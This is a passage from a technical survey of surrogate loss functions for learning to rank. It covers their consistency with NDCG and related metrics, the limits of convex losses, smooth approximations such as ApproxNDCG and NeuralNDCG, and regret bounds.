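then has its minimum at $s = h(g)$. The converse explains why the class is so narrow. Under smoothness conditions, and apart from terms that depend only on the labels, no other losses have the mean as their best prediction for every distribution.

Every choice of $F$ and $h$ leads to the same ranking in the limit, but the choice can matter a great deal when the model is limited. Acharyya and colleagues trained linear rankers on the web-search benchmark MQ2007 with two of these losses. Although both losses are consistent, normalised squared loss reached an NDCG of 0.693 and the normalised generalised divergence only 0.551.

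### Order-preserving losses and standardised labels

Buffoni and colleagues construct consistent losses in two separate steps. They find a loss that, when minimized, sorts items by whatever weights it is given, and they convert the labels into the right weights for the metric.

Let $\Phi(s, a)$ be a loss that takes scores $s$ and non-negative weights $a$. It is order-preserving if, for every bounded random weight vector $A$, the expected loss attains its minimum and every minimiser has $s_i > s_j$ whenever $\mathbb{E}[A_i] > \mathbb{E}[A_j]$. Squared loss is order-preserving because its minimiser is $\mathbb{E}[A]$.

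A standardisation function $u$ maps each label vector $r$ to a weight vector $u(r)$ such that, for every label distribution, using the average weights $\mathbb{E}[u(r)]$ as scores maximises the expected value of the metric. The combined surrogate is $\Phi(s, u(r))$.

The proof that this combination is consistent is short. Let $s^*$ minimise the expected loss.

1. Because $\Phi$ is order-preserving, $s^*_i > s^*_j$ whenever $\mathbb{E}[u_i(r)] > \mathbb{E}[u_j(r)]$. So $s^*$ can differ in order from $\mathbb{E}[u(r)]$ only by breaking ties.
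2. Because $u$ is a standardisation function, sorting by $\mathbb{E}[u(r)]$ with random tie-breaking is optimal.
3. An average over tie-breaks can equal the best possible value only if every one of them reaches that value. So the way in which $s^*$ breaks the ties is harmless, and $s^*$ is optimal.

This argument covers exact minimisers, but consistency also concerns scores whose loss is close to the minimum. For squared loss the argument extends directly, because scores with nearly minimal loss lie near the minimiser, and a small enough change can't reverse the order of two different scores. A non-convex loss needs a separate check, because it could approach its minimum along badly ordered scores that diverge to infinity.

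For DCG and NDCG, cut off at rank $K$, the weights are

$$u_i^{\mathrm{DCG}}(r) = 2^{r_i} - 1, \qquad u_i^{\mathrm{NDCG}}(r) = \frac{2^{r_i} - 1}{\max_{\sigma} \mathrm{DCG@}K(\sigma, r)}.$$

The optimal ranking sorts items by expected gain for DCG and by expected normalised gain for NDCG. The cut-off affects the NDCG weights because gains are divided by the ideal DCG at that cut-off. In the ambiguous query example, where the labels are $(1,0,0)$ with probability $p$ and $(0,1,1)$ otherwise, the ideal DCG@1 is 1 in both cases, so the best ranking for NDCG@1 puts item 1 first only when $p > 0.5$. The best ranking for full NDCG puts it first when $p > 0.380$. A loss that is consistent with NDCG can therefore be inconsistent with NDCG@1.

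Buffoni and colleagues also prove a converse for order-preserving losses that are convex and treat all items alike. If such a loss is consistent with a metric when it receives bounded weights $u(r)$, then $u$ must be a standardisation function for that metric. Whether a consistent loss of this kind exists therefore depends only on whether the metric has a standardisation function. Average precision, another common ranking metric, does not have one. Suppose four items have the labels $(1,1,0,0)$ or $(0,0,1,1)$, each with probability one half. By symmetry, a standardisation function would have to give all four items the same average weight, so every order would have to be equally good. Under NDCG, all 24 orders do have the same expected value, 0.785, but expected average precision is 0.708 for the order 1, 2, 3, 4 and 0.667 for 1, 3, 2, 4.

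According to *On ranking via sorting by estimated expected utility* (2020), if minimising some convex loss is consistent with a ranking metric, whether NDCG or another, then a suitable regression with squared loss is also consistent with it.

### A pairwise loss with the right weights

Buffoni and colleagues adapt another order-preserving loss from Tong Zhang's work on classification:

$$\Phi(s, a) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} a_i \sum_{j=1}^{m} \phi(s_i - s_j),$$

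where $\phi$ is convex, differentiable and non-increasing, with $\phi(t) < \phi(-t)$ for $t > 0$ and $\phi'(0) < 0$. The slope of $\phi$ must also reach zero at some positive $t$, so that the best scores are finite.

Taking the expectation only replaces each weight $a_i$ with its mean. Suppose item $i$ has a larger mean weight than item $k$ but a lower score. Swapping the two scores leaves every other item's contribution unchanged and pairs the larger weight with the smaller of the two inner sums, so the loss falls. If the scores are equal, raising $s_i$ slightly and lowering $s_k$ by the same amount also reduces the loss. The minimiser therefore sorts items by mean weight.

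The older pairwise losses include $\phi(s_i - s_j)$ only when item $i$ has the higher label, so they use only the order of the labels, which is not enough for consistency with NDCG. Duchi and colleagues also give the consistent version, but they print $\phi(s_j - s_i)$ with the weight of item $i$. With a non-increasing $\phi$, this rewards low scores for relevant items, so the difference should be $s_i - s_j$.

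### The divisor depends on all the labels

The normalised gain of one item depends on the labels of the others, so the average relevance of each item is not enough to determine the best ranking. Suppose that in one population of users, half want only item 1 and half want items 2 and 3, while in a second population, half want items 1 and 2 and half want only item 3. Each item is relevant to half the users in both populations. But $g$ is $(0.5, 0.307, 0.307)$ in the first and $(0.307, 0.307, 0.5)$ in the second, so item 1 should come first in the first population and item 3 in the second.

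This makes partial labels a serious problem. Chaudhuri and Tewari study an online learning system that receives only the label of the item it ranked first. Such a system could not distinguish the two populations, however long it ran. They prove that for every NDCG-consistent surrogate there is a sequence of labels on which such a system's average excess loss doesn't shrink to zero. The result doesn't apply to squared loss on raw labels, because its best scores depend only on each item's average label, but that loss is inconsistent with NDCG.

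### Repairing squared loss and cross-entropy

For squared loss the repair is to replace the gains by normalised gains:

$$\varphi(s, r) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \left(s_i - \frac{G(r_i)}{N(r)}\right)^2.$$

The minimiser is $g$. Chaudhuri and Tewari credit this version to Ravikumar and colleagues.

For cross-entropy, the new targets are $t_i(r) = G(r_i)/N(r)$, and their sum is $T(r) = \sum_i t_i(r)$. No discount exceeds 1, so the ideal DCG $N(r)$ is at most the sum of the gains, and $T(r)$ is at least 1. $T(r)$ equals 1 only if the list has a single relevant item. For the labels $(0,1,1)$, $T(r)$ is $2/1.631 = 1.226$.

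Rescaling the targets to sum to one again makes the loss inconsistent with NDCG. Dividing $G(r_i)/N(r)$ by $T(r)$ cancels the ideal DCG and leaves the gains over their sum, which the ambiguous query example has already shown to be inconsistent. Acharyya and colleagues remark that NDCG normalisation has no effect on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and therefore use plain ListNet as their baseline for that divergence. Their remark is true if the targets must sum to one, but the baseline is then not consistent with NDCG.

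Another mistake is to put the new targets into a simplified formula for cross-entropy. When the targets sum to one, the loss equals $-\sum_i t_i s_i + \log \sum_j e^{s_j}$. When they sum to some other value $T(r)$, adding a constant $c$ to every score changes this expression by $c\,(1 - T(r))$. If $T(r) > 1$, training can therefore lower the loss without bound by raising all the scores together.

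The form that works keeps the logarithm of the softmax intact:

$$\varphi(s, r) = -\sum_{i=1}^{m} t_i(r) \log P_i(s) = -\sum_{i=1}^{m} t_i(r)\, s_i + T(r) \log \sum_{j=1}^{m} e^{s_j}.$$

Here the log-sum term is multiplied by $T(r)$, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the loss. The expected loss is $-\sum_i g_i \log P_i(s)$. Dividing it by the constant $\sum_j g_j$ gives a cross-entropy with the fixed target $g_i / \sum_j g_j$. It is smallest when the softmax probabilities equal that target, which happens when the scores are $\log g_i$ plus any shared constant.

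This division can't change the order, because it happens after averaging and uses the same number for every label vector. Rescaling each list's targets separately before averaging can change the order.

The loss also satisfies the corollary's condition. If $g_i > g_j$ but item $i$ scores no higher than item $j$, then $P_i(s) \le P_j(s)$. The softmax probabilities therefore stay at least a fixed distance from their target, and the expected loss stays at least a fixed amount above its infimum. This holds even when some $g_i$ is zero and the infimum is not attained.

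The generalised divergence offers an alternative without a softmax. Leaving out terms that don't depend on the scores, it is

$$\varphi(s, r) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \left(e^{s_i} - t_i(r)\, s_i\right).$$

This loss is the modified ListNet loss of Chaudhuri and Tewari with $e^{r_i}$ replaced by the normalised gain. Setting the derivative of its expectation to zero gives $e^{s_i} = g_i$. The minimiser is unique when every $g_i$ is positive, so the loss fits the characterisation theorem more directly. A drawback is that it also fixes the overall level of the scores, which does not affect the ranking.

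The table applies these losses to the ambiguous query at two values of $p$, one on each side of the NDCG threshold of 0.380. Each cell gives the value for item 1, then the value shared by items 2 and 3. These values are the best scores for squared loss, the best probabilities for the softmax losses, and the best $e^{s_i}$ for the generalised divergence.

| Loss | $p = 0.35$ | $p = 0.45$ | Right order |
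|---|---|---|---|
| Squared, raw gains | 0.350, 0.650 | 0.450, 0.550 | only at 0.35 |
| Squared, normalised gains | 0.350, 0.399 | 0.450, 0.337 | both |
| Cross-entropy, targets rescaled to sum to 1 | 0.350, 0.325 | 0.450, 0.275 | only at 0.45 |
| Cross-entropy, normalised gains as weights | 0.305, 0.347 | 0.400, 0.300 | both |
| Generalised divergence, normalised gains | 0.350, 0.399 | 0.450, 0.337 | both |

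### When is plain cross-entropy already consistent?

Bruch's two harmless settings, a single click per query and a single label vector per query, are both instances of a more general condition. With the gains over their sum as targets, the items end up in order of

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{G(r_i)}{\sum_j G(r_j)}\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{T(r)} \cdot \frac{G(r_i)}{N(r)}\right].$$

If $T(r)$ is the same for every label vector that can occur for a given query, the factor $1/T(r)$ comes out of the expectation and the order is right.

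Having exactly one relevant item per list is enough, whatever its grade, because $T(r)$ is then constant. For the same reason, binary labels are enough if each query has a fixed number of relevant items, such as three. This number may differ between queries.

With ListNet's original softmax targets, the single relevant item must also always have the same grade, whichever item it is. For example, suppose two items have the labels $(3, 0)$ with probability 0.4 and $(0, 1)$ with probability 0.6. Only one item is relevant in each case, so the expected normalised gains are 0.4 and 0.6, and item 2 should come first. But the average softmax targets are 0.542 and 0.458, which puts item 1 first.

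If the list determines the labels, $T(r)$ is trivially constant. But minimizing the raw squared loss, the ListNet loss or the cosine loss then also gives the right order, so the assumption is no reason to prefer cross-entropy. It also removes the noise that makes consistency difficult.

Labels can be random given the query even when each query occurs only once in the dataset, with one set of grades, because a second annotator might have graded the same pages differently. If queries vary continuously, they may never repeat, even in unlimited data, and the conditional label distribution can still be as noisy as in the ambiguous example. A sufficiently flexible model can order the training lists correctly because their labels are fixed, but that doesn't guarantee the best expected NDCG on new judgments.

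Collecting many judgments for each query and combining them before computing the loss is a legitimate way to obtain nearly fixed labels. Duchi and colleagues develop such procedures, the simplest of which is averaging. As the number of judgments grows, the average settles on a fixed value. But averaging changes the goal from the average NDCG of individual users to the NDCG of an averaged user. At $p = 0.45$, the average gains in the ambiguous query are 0.45 for item 1 and 0.55 for each of the others, so items 2 and 3 come first, whereas the order that gives individual users the highest NDCG on average starts with item 1. Whether the fixed-label assumption is acceptable depends on which goal the ranker is supposed to serve.

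### Is softmax loss DCG-consistent or NDCG-consistent?

Recent papers on recommender systems appear to contradict the finding that ListNet is inconsistent. Pu and colleagues (2025) refer to an NDCG-consistent approximation in their title but call softmax loss DCG-consistent in the text. *Is Softmax Loss all you need?* (Pu, Lian and Chen, 2026) also calls it DCG-consistent, and a footnote adds that this assumes binary labels. Both papers cite Ravikumar and colleagues for the result.

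The weight on each relevant item explains the disagreement. The 2026 paper defines softmax loss as the sum of $-\log P_i(s)$ over the relevant items, so each has weight 1 however many there are. The probabilities that minimize the expected loss are then proportional to each item's chance of being relevant. With binary labels this chance is the expected gain, so the loss is consistent with DCG, but not with NDCG when the number of relevant items varies.

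Another footnote in the same paper describes softmax loss as a divergence from the labels divided by their sum. That is a different loss, with weight 1 over the number of relevant items. It sorts by the expected share of the relevant items that each item represents, which is optimal for recall@k, the fraction of relevant items that appear in the top $k$. In general it is consistent with neither DCG nor NDCG. The ambiguous query separates all the versions:

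| Weight of each relevant item | Item 1 first when $p$ exceeds | Consistent with (binary labels) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | DCG |
| 1 / number of relevant items | 0.333 | recall@k |
| 1 / ideal DCG | 0.380 | NDCG |

With exactly one relevant item per list, all three weights equal 1 and the losses are identical. If labels are binary and each query has some other fixed number of relevant items, the weights differ only by a constant factor, which affects neither the order nor the consistency. Under this label model, "DCG-consistent" and "NDCG-consistent" mean the same thing.

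The 2025 paper comes close to this model because its training data are pairs of a context (such as a user) and one item that user interacted with. If each pair counts as a separate list with one relevant item, the paper's title is accurate. If the metric instead treats all of a user's items as one list, the weights depend on how the pairs are drawn. Pooling all the pairs gives each item weight 1, so a user with two relevant items has twice the influence of a user with one. Drawing a user first and then one of that user's items gives each item a weight of 1 divided by the number of that user's items. Neither scheme produces the NDCG weights when different users with the same context have different numbers of relevant items.

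### Approximations of softmax loss

The RG² loss in the 2025 paper replaces the softmax loss by a squared form that comes from a Taylor expansion and is cheaper to minimise over a very large catalogue. Pu and colleagues state that it inherits DCG consistency. A short derivation shows why the order can survive such an approximation. Around equal scores, to second order,

$$\log \sum_{j=1}^{m} e^{s_j} \approx \log m + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} s_j + \frac{1}{2m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} s_j^2 - \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} s_j\right)^2.$$

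Let $q_i$ be the probability that item $i$ is the one relevant item. Subtracting $\sum_i q_i s_i$ from the expansion gives the approximate expected loss, and setting its derivatives to zero gives $s_i = m q_i - 1$ plus any constant. Without the last term of the expansion, the solution is exactly $m q_i - 1$. The scores that minimize softmax loss are $\log q_i$ plus a constant, so the approximation changes the spacing of the scores but not their order, even where the scores are too large for the expansion to be accurate. Like softmax loss, RG² is therefore consistent with NDCG when each list has one relevant item, and when the number varies, its consistency depends on the weights.

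The 2026 paper reaches the same conclusion for sparsemax, a relative of softmax that gives low-scoring items a probability of exactly zero. Many score vectors then produce the same probabilities, so the minimiser isn't unique even after fixing the constant that can be added to every score. But sparsemax never gives a lower-scoring item a higher probability than a higher-scoring one. Wrongly ordered scores therefore can't produce probabilities close to the target, which is all that Duchi and colleagues' corollary requires. The drawback is that an irrelevant item with probability zero receives no gradient during training.

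Sparsemax needs targets that sum to one, so normalised gains don't fit it directly. Dividing the normalised gains by $C = m / \sum_{k=1}^{m} d(k)$, the largest value that $T(r)$ can take, and assigning the remaining $1 - T(r)/C$ to a dummy item makes the targets sum to one. The dummy is left out of the final ranking. Every list has the same divisor $C$, so the real items keep the order of $g$.

Two other shortcuts, sampled softmax and noise-contrastive estimation, compare the relevant item with a random sample of the others. According to the 2026 paper, they preserve consistency only as the number of sampled items grows. Hierarchical softmax, which arranges the items in a tree and multiplies the probabilities of the branches, doesn't preserve consistency.

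## Can a convex loss be consistent with NDCG, and do smooth approximations do better?

Some convex losses, such as squared loss on normalised gains, are consistent with NDCG. Three other common ranking metrics (average precision, expected reciprocal rank and pairwise disagreement) have no consistent convex loss if the ranking comes from sorting one score per item. Smooth approximations of NDCG give up convexity to follow the metric more closely. They are also consistent when the scores are unrestricted, but gradient descent can get stuck before it reaches the right order.

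### What convexity rules out

A loss is convex if, between any two score vectors, it never rises above the straight line that joins its values at those two vectors. A convex loss has no poor local minima, which is why most ranking methods use one. (This concerns the loss as a function of the scores. If a neural network produces the scores, the loss is generally not convex in the network's parameters.)

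Convexity also limits which metrics a loss can be consistent with. If two score vectors both have nearly minimal expected loss, so does every vector between them. Calauzènes and colleagues use this to derive a necessary condition on the metric. If a convex loss is consistent with the metric, and two optimal rankings place items $i$ and $j$ in opposite orders, then some score vector with $s_i = s_j$ must give an optimal ranking however its ties are broken.

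1. Near-minimisers of a consistent loss produce every optimal ranking, not just one of them. To see why, mix in a small probability of labels that make one chosen optimal ranking the only best one. Some near-minimisers must then produce that ranking. The lowest loss that each ranking can approach varies continuously with the label distribution, so this remains true as the added probability shrinks to zero.
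2. Take a near-minimiser $u$ that puts $i$ above $j$ and a near-minimiser $v$ that puts $j$ above $i$. By convexity, the whole segment from $u$ to $v$ consists of near-minimisers.
3. The difference $s_i - s_j$ changes sign along the segment, so it is zero somewhere. The loss is consistent, so every ranking compatible with the scores at that point is optimal.

The first step assumes that, for each item, there are labels for which the metric depends only on that item's rank and strictly improves as the item ranks higher. NDCG and the three other metrics all satisfy this assumption.

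Expected reciprocal rank (ERR) fails the test. It models a user who reads down the list and stops at the first satisfying page, and it is the expected value of one over the rank where the user stops, counting zero if no page satisfies. With binary labels, a relevant page satisfies the user with probability 1/2. The three-item example of Calauzènes and colleagues is the ambiguous query again: only item 1 is relevant with probability $p$, and only items 2 and 3 are relevant otherwise. At $p = 0.4$ the expected ERR depends on where item 1 stands:

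| Rank of item 1 | Expected ERR |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.400 |
| 2 | 0.450 |
| 3 | 0.442 |

The optimal rankings are therefore 2, 1, 3 and 3, 1, 2, and the same two are optimal for every $p$ between 1/3 and 1/2. These rankings differ only by swapping items 2 and 3, so a consistent convex loss would need a score vector with $s_2 = s_3$ that is compatible with only these two rankings. But if items 2 and 3 tie, item 1 scores above both, below both or the same as both. In each case at least one compatible ranking puts item 1 first or last, which is suboptimal, so no convex loss is consistent with ERR.

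Average precision fails in the opposite way. At $p = 5/13$, its expected value is 0.744 when item 1 is first or last and 0.705 when item 1 is in the middle. The optimal rankings 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 1 order items 1 and 2 differently, but whenever those two items' scores tie, some ranking compatible with the scores puts item 1 in the middle.

Pairwise disagreement counts the stated preferences that a ranking reverses. Suppose the feedback is the full order 1, 2, 3 with probability 0.25, and only "3 before 1" with probability 0.75. The best rankings are 2, 3, 1 and 3, 1, 2, which reverse 0.5 preferences on average. These two rankings order items 2 and 3 differently, but a tie between those items also allows 3, 2, 1 or 1, 2, 3, which reverse 0.75 preferences on average.

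### Why NDCG passes

If two optimal rankings for NDCG order items $i$ and $j$ differently, the items have the same expected normalised gain, $g_i = g_j$. The score vector $s = g$ gives these items the same score, and every way of breaking the tie is optimal. The same argument applies to DCG with expected gains. In the ambiguous query, items 2 and 3 always have the same $g$, so giving them the same score does not lower expected NDCG. At $p = 0.380$ all three values are equal, so all six rankings are optimal.

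Passing this test doesn't prove that a consistent convex loss exists. For NDCG, we know that one does because normalised squared loss is both convex and consistent. For ranking metrics in general, Calauzènes and Usunier proved in *On ranking via sorting by estimated expected utility* that a consistent convex loss exists if and only if the optimal rankings are always connected, meaning that any optimal ranking can be turned into any other by swapping neighbours without passing through a suboptimal ranking. ERR doesn't meet this condition at $p = 0.4$, because every swap of neighbours in 2, 1, 3 moves item 1 out of the middle.

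They also construct the regression target for item $i$ by summing the metric over all rankings that put $i$ first. For NDCG, this sum is a positive constant times the item's normalised gain, plus a term that is the same for every item in the list. In the ambiguous query, putting item 1 first instead of item 2 raises the average NDCG by 0.435 for the labels $(1,0,0)$ and lowers it by 0.266 for $(0,1,1)$. The two items' expected targets are equal when $0.435\,p = 0.266\,(1-p)$, which again gives the threshold of 0.380.

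Connectedness also affects how hard the metric is to optimise. For a connected metric such as NDCG, swapping adjacent items can turn any suboptimal ranking into an optimal one without ever making the expected metric worse. Calauzènes and Usunier drew random label distributions for eight items and found that ERR had several local optima in nearly 70% of them. The best scores for ERR may also have to jump when the label distribution changes slightly between queries, whereas $g$ changes smoothly.

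### How many numbers per list?

The impossibility results above assume one score per item and a ranking produced by sorting. *Convex Calibration Dimension for Multiclass Loss Matrices* (Ramaswamy and Agarwal, 2014) drops both assumptions. It defines the convex calibration dimension as the smallest number of real outputs per list for which some convex loss is consistent with the metric, where any rule may be used to turn the outputs into a ranking.

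| Metric | Outputs for $m$ items | For 10 items |
|---|---|---|
| NDCG | at most $m$ | at most 10 |
| Pairwise disagreement | $m(m-1)/2 - 2$ to $m(m-1)/2$ | 43 to 45 |
| Average precision | $m(m-1)/2 - 4$ to $m(m+1)/2$ | 41 to 55 |

A convex approach to the two harder metrics therefore exists, but it requires learning roughly one number for every pair of items, and turning those numbers into a ranking may be computationally hard.

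NDCG needs so few outputs because the $m$ expected normalised gains determine the expected NDCG of every ranking. *Non-Stationary Online Structured Prediction with Surrogate Losses* decomposes NDCG into an inner product of a label vector, $G(r)/N(r)$, and a ranking vector, $(d(\sigma(1)), \dots, d(\sigma(m)))$, using the labels themselves as gains. In that paper, Sakaue, Bao and Cao use the decomposition to build a convex, smooth surrogate for NDCG called a convolutional Fenchel–Young loss. Average precision has no such decomposition because it contains products of two labels, so the best ranking depends on how often two items are relevant together.

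The bound for NDCG is nearly exact. The discounts in a ranking always have the same sum, so the rankings span only $m-1$ dimensions. Ramaswamy and Agarwal's general bounds then put the convex calibration dimension of NDCG at $m-1$ or $m-2$. A surrogate with one score per item therefore uses at most two more scores than necessary.

### ApproxNDCG

If a convex loss is already consistent with NDCG, a non-convex one needs some other advantage. Calauzènes and colleagues note that a convex loss cannot approximate NDCG closely over the whole range of scores. This is harmless with unlimited data and a flexible model, because only the nearly optimal scores matter. A limited model may never reach those scores, and training it with a loss that resembles NDCG everywhere may then give a better ranking among the imperfect ones it can produce.

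ApproxNDCG, which Qin, Liu and Li introduced in 2010, replaces each item's rank by a smooth estimate. The exact rank is one plus the number of items that score higher. ApproxNDCG counts these items with a sigmoid:

$$\hat\sigma(i) = 1 + \sum_{j \ne i} \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha (s_j - s_i)}}.$$

An item scored far above $i$ adds almost 1 to the estimated rank $\hat\sigma(i)$, an item scored far below adds almost 0, and an item with the same score adds 1/2. The loss is the negative of NDCG with $d(\hat\sigma(i))$ as the discount. The parameter $\alpha$ is an inverse temperature. As it grows, the estimated ranks approach the exact ranks wherever there are no ties.

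In the four-item example with scores 2.1, 1.9, 0.4 and 0.3 for B, A, D and C, the exact NDCG is 0.835. With $\alpha = 10$, the estimated ranks are 1.12, 1.88, 3.27 and 3.73, and ApproxNDCG is 0.830. With $\alpha = 1$, the estimated ranks move towards the middle, to 1.75, 1.90, 3.14 and 3.22, and ApproxNDCG is 0.756.

### The swap argument

A short derivation shows that these distortions don't reverse the order of the best scores. Write $D_i(s) = d(\hat\sigma(i))$. Since $D_i$ doesn't depend on the labels, the expected value of ApproxNDCG is

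$$F(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} g_i\, D_i(s),$$

with the same $g$ as for NDCG itself. Suppose $g_i > g_j$ but $s_i < s_j$. Swapping the two scores exchanges $D_i$ and $D_j$. It leaves the estimated rank of every other item unchanged, because that rank is a sum over all its competitors. So $F$ changes by

$$(g_i - g_j)\,\big(D_j(s) - D_i(s)\big).$$

This is positive because the higher-scoring item has the smaller estimated rank and so the larger discount. If the permitted set of score vectors is closed under such swaps, no maximiser of expected ApproxNDCG puts two items in the wrong order. Unconstrained scores satisfy this condition.

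Ties need separate treatment because swapping equal scores changes nothing. If $g_i > g_j$ and $s_i = s_j$, raising $s_i$ slightly and lowering $s_j$ by the same amount increases $F$. The set must therefore allow this small change as well.

With free scores, $F$ has no maximiser. It approaches its upper limit, the best expected NDCG, as correctly ordered scores move infinitely far apart, so proving consistency requires showing that badly ordered scores cannot approach the same limit. The proof uses the Plackett–Luce model, which draws a random ranking from the scores. With scores $\alpha s$, the model ranks $j$ above $i$ with the probability given by the sigmoid, so $\hat\sigma(i)$ is the average rank of item $i$. The logarithmic discount is a convex function of rank, so the discount at the average rank is at most the average discount. ApproxNDCG is therefore at most the expected NDCG of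 a Plackett–Luce ranking. The most probable Plackett–Luce ranking sorts the items by score and has a probability of at least $1/m!$. If that ranking is suboptimal, expected ApproxNDCG stays below the limit by at least $1/m!$ times the ranking's NDCG regret. The same bound applies to any suboptimal way of breaking a tie. ApproxNDCG with free scores is therefore consistent with NDCG.

The Plackett–Luce average can also be used as a loss itself. Calauzènes and Usunier prove that averaging any ranking metric this way gives a consistent loss, even for ERR and average precision, for which no convex loss is consistent. But they also show that for such metrics, every bounded, consistent loss without arbitrarily steep slopes has poor local optima for some label distributions. This second theorem doesn't apply to NDCG.

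### NeuralNDCG

Pobrotyn and Białobrzeski smooth the sorting operation instead of the ranks. Sorting a list amounts to multiplying it by a permutation matrix, whose entry in row $k$ and column $i$ is 1 if item $i$ has rank $k$ and 0 otherwise. They use a relaxation called NeuralSort, which replaces row $k$ by

$$\hat P_{k} = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{(m + 1 - 2k)\,s - a}{\tau}\right), \qquad a_i = \sum_{j=1}^{m} |s_i - s_j|.$$

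As a function of one item's score, the expression before the division by $\tau$ has slope 1 just below the score of the item at rank $k$ and slope $-1$ just above it. The softmax therefore gives the item at rank $k$ the largest weight, and all the weight as the temperature $\tau$ goes to zero.

Each row sums to one, but a column may not, so an item could count more or less than once. Sinkhorn scaling repairs this by normalising rows and columns in turn until both sum to one. NeuralNDCG is then

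$$\frac{1}{N(r)} \sum_{k=1}^{m} d(k) \sum_{i=1}^{m} \hat P_{ki}\, G(r_i).$$

To compute NDCG@k, one stops the outer sum at the cut-off. ApproxNDCG needs a second approximation to apply the cut-off because its estimated ranks aren't whole numbers.

The swap argument extends to NeuralNDCG, with $D_i(s) = \sum_k \hat P_{ki}\, d(k)$ as the average discount of item $i$. If $s_i > s_j$, the ratio $\hat P_{ki}/\hat P_{kj}$ falls as $k$ increases, and Sinkhorn scaling doesn't change this. The scaling makes both columns sum to one, so item $i$ has more of its weight at the top ranks and therefore a larger average discount. Without the scaling, the column sums could differ and this step would fail.

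Consistency also follows when the scores are free. After scaling, the $D_i$ are averages of the true discounts. If $g_i > g_j$ but $D_i \le D_j$, the expected value stays a fixed distance below the best expected NDCG.

### The price of smoothness

Training with ApproxNDCG can fail to reach the optimum, where the order is right, even with only two items whose labels are known. Let items 1 and 2 have labels 2 and 1, so that their gains are 3 and 1, and suppose that item 2 wrongly has the higher score. Increasing its lead moves its estimated rank towards 1 and item 1's towards 2 by the same amount. The discount is 3.8 times as steep at rank 1 as at rank 2, which outweighs the threefold difference in gain. Once item 2's lead exceeds about $2.4/\alpha$, gradient descent therefore widens it further. ApproxNDCG then approaches 0.797, whereas the correct order would give 1.

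The trap is wider when the items are closer in value. If exactly one of two items is relevant, item 1 with probability 0.6 and item 2 with probability 0.4, the trap begins at a lead of only $0.66/\alpha$. The Plackett–Luce average has no trap with two items, because its value always rises with the probability of the better order. ApproxNDCG has the trap because it applies a convex discount to an average rank.

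The starting point therefore matters. *Large-scale Stochastic Optimization of NDCG Surrogates for Deep Learning with Provable Convergence* (2022) recommends a warm-up with listwise cross-entropy before switching to a smooth version of NDCG. The warm-up only has to bring the scores close enough to the right order, so its loss need not be consistent with NDCG. Log-ratio scores have an advantage here because they all start at zero, outside the two-item trap, if the trained policy starts as a copy of the reference policy.

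Gradients vanish at low temperature. A sigmoid's slope is largest at a tie and falls off equally on both sides, so a badly misordered pair contributes as little to the gradient as a correctly ordered pair with the same score gap. *Optimize What You Evaluate With* (2020) attributes the difficulty of training with a plain sigmoid to this symmetric, bell-shaped gradient. *Optimization of Rank Losses for Image Retrieval* (2023) treats the gradient as negligible beyond a score gap of $\tau \ln\frac{1-\epsilon}{\epsilon}$, where $\tau$ is the sigmoid's temperature, $1/\alpha$ in the notation above. With $\tau = \epsilon = 0.01$, this gap is about 0.05, and the slope there is 4% of its peak. For NeuralNDCG, Pobrotyn and Białobrzeski report that a lower temperature increases the variance of the gradients.

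Zhao and colleagues point out that only the product $\alpha\beta$ matters for log-ratio scores, since $\beta$ multiplies every score. They set $\alpha = 25$ and $\beta = 0.1$, so the product is 2.5. The slope then falls to 4% of its peak when the log-ratios of two responses, before multiplication by $\beta$, differ by 1.84. For 200-token responses, that is an average difference of less than 0.01 per token.

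A high temperature (small $\alpha$) keeps the gradients from vanishing but distorts the objective. A model can compensate by spreading its scores further apart, but only if the scores are unbounded. Suppose exactly one of three items is relevant, with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 for items 1, 2 and 3, the scores must lie between −1 and 1, and $\alpha = 1$. Expected ApproxNDCG is then largest at the scores 1, −1 and −1, because raising item 2 above item 3 would also bring it closer to item 1, which would lower the objective more than separating items 2 and 3 would raise it. Breaking the tie at random gives an expected NDCG of 0.783, compared with 0.802 for the correct order. At $\alpha = 5$, the best scores put all three items in the correct order.

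Such bounds occur in practice. Pobrotyn and Białobrzeski found that training with NeuralNDCG worked less well on raw scores, so they passed the scores through a tanh function, which confines them to this same range. They tried values from 0.01 to 100 for the smoothing parameters of both losses, and none improved on 1.

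## How much NDCG does a small surrogate loss guarantee?

Consistency describes what happens when the surrogate loss reaches its minimum. Training stops short of that, so what a small but non-zero loss implies for NDCG also matters. A regret bound compares the model with the best possible ranking and guarantees that the NDCG regret is small if the surrogate regret is small. A lower bound guarantees only that NDCG is at least some function of the loss, without comparing the model with the best possible ranking.

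For the repaired squared loss and the repaired cross-entropy, NDCG regret is at most a constant times the square root of the surrogate regret. The most widely known lower bound on NDCG based on cross-entropy is much weaker, and on short lists it is often below the NDCG of the worst possible ranking.

### From squared error to NDCG regret

Write $d_\sigma$ for the vector of discounts $(d(\sigma(1)), \dots, d(\sigma(m)))$ that a ranking $\sigma$ gives the items. Its expected NDCG is then the inner product $g \cdot d_\sigma$. Let $\sigma$ sort the items by the scores $s$, and let $\sigma^*$ be an optimal ranking. The NDCG regret is

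$$\begin{aligned} g \cdot (d_{\sigma^*} - d_\sigma) &= (g - s) \cdot (d_{\sigma^*} - d_\sigma) + s \cdot (d_{\sigma^*} - d_\sigma) \\ &\le (g - s) \cdot (d_{\sigma^*} - d_\sigma) \\ &\le \|d_{\sigma^*} - d_\sigma\| \, \|g - s\|. \end{aligned}$$

The second line holds because $\sigma$ sorts by $s$, so no other ranking has a larger inner product with $s$. The third follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Cossock and Zhang proved a bound of this type for DCG, and the same argument applies to NDCG if gains are replaced with normalised gains.

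The distance between two discount vectors is largest when one ranking reverses the other. For four items it is

$$\sqrt{2(1 - 0.431)^2 + 2(0.631 - 0.5)^2} = 0.826.$$

Cossock and Zhang bound the two discount vectors separately, which gives $\sqrt{2\sum_k d(k)^2}$, or 1.92 for four items. The smaller constant, 0.826, is the best possible. Suppose the expected normalised gains are 0.357, 0.313, 0.287 and 0.243, and the scores are all very close to 0.3 but in the reverse order. The error $\|g - s\|$ is then 0.083 and the NDCG regret is 0.068, which is 0.826 times the error.

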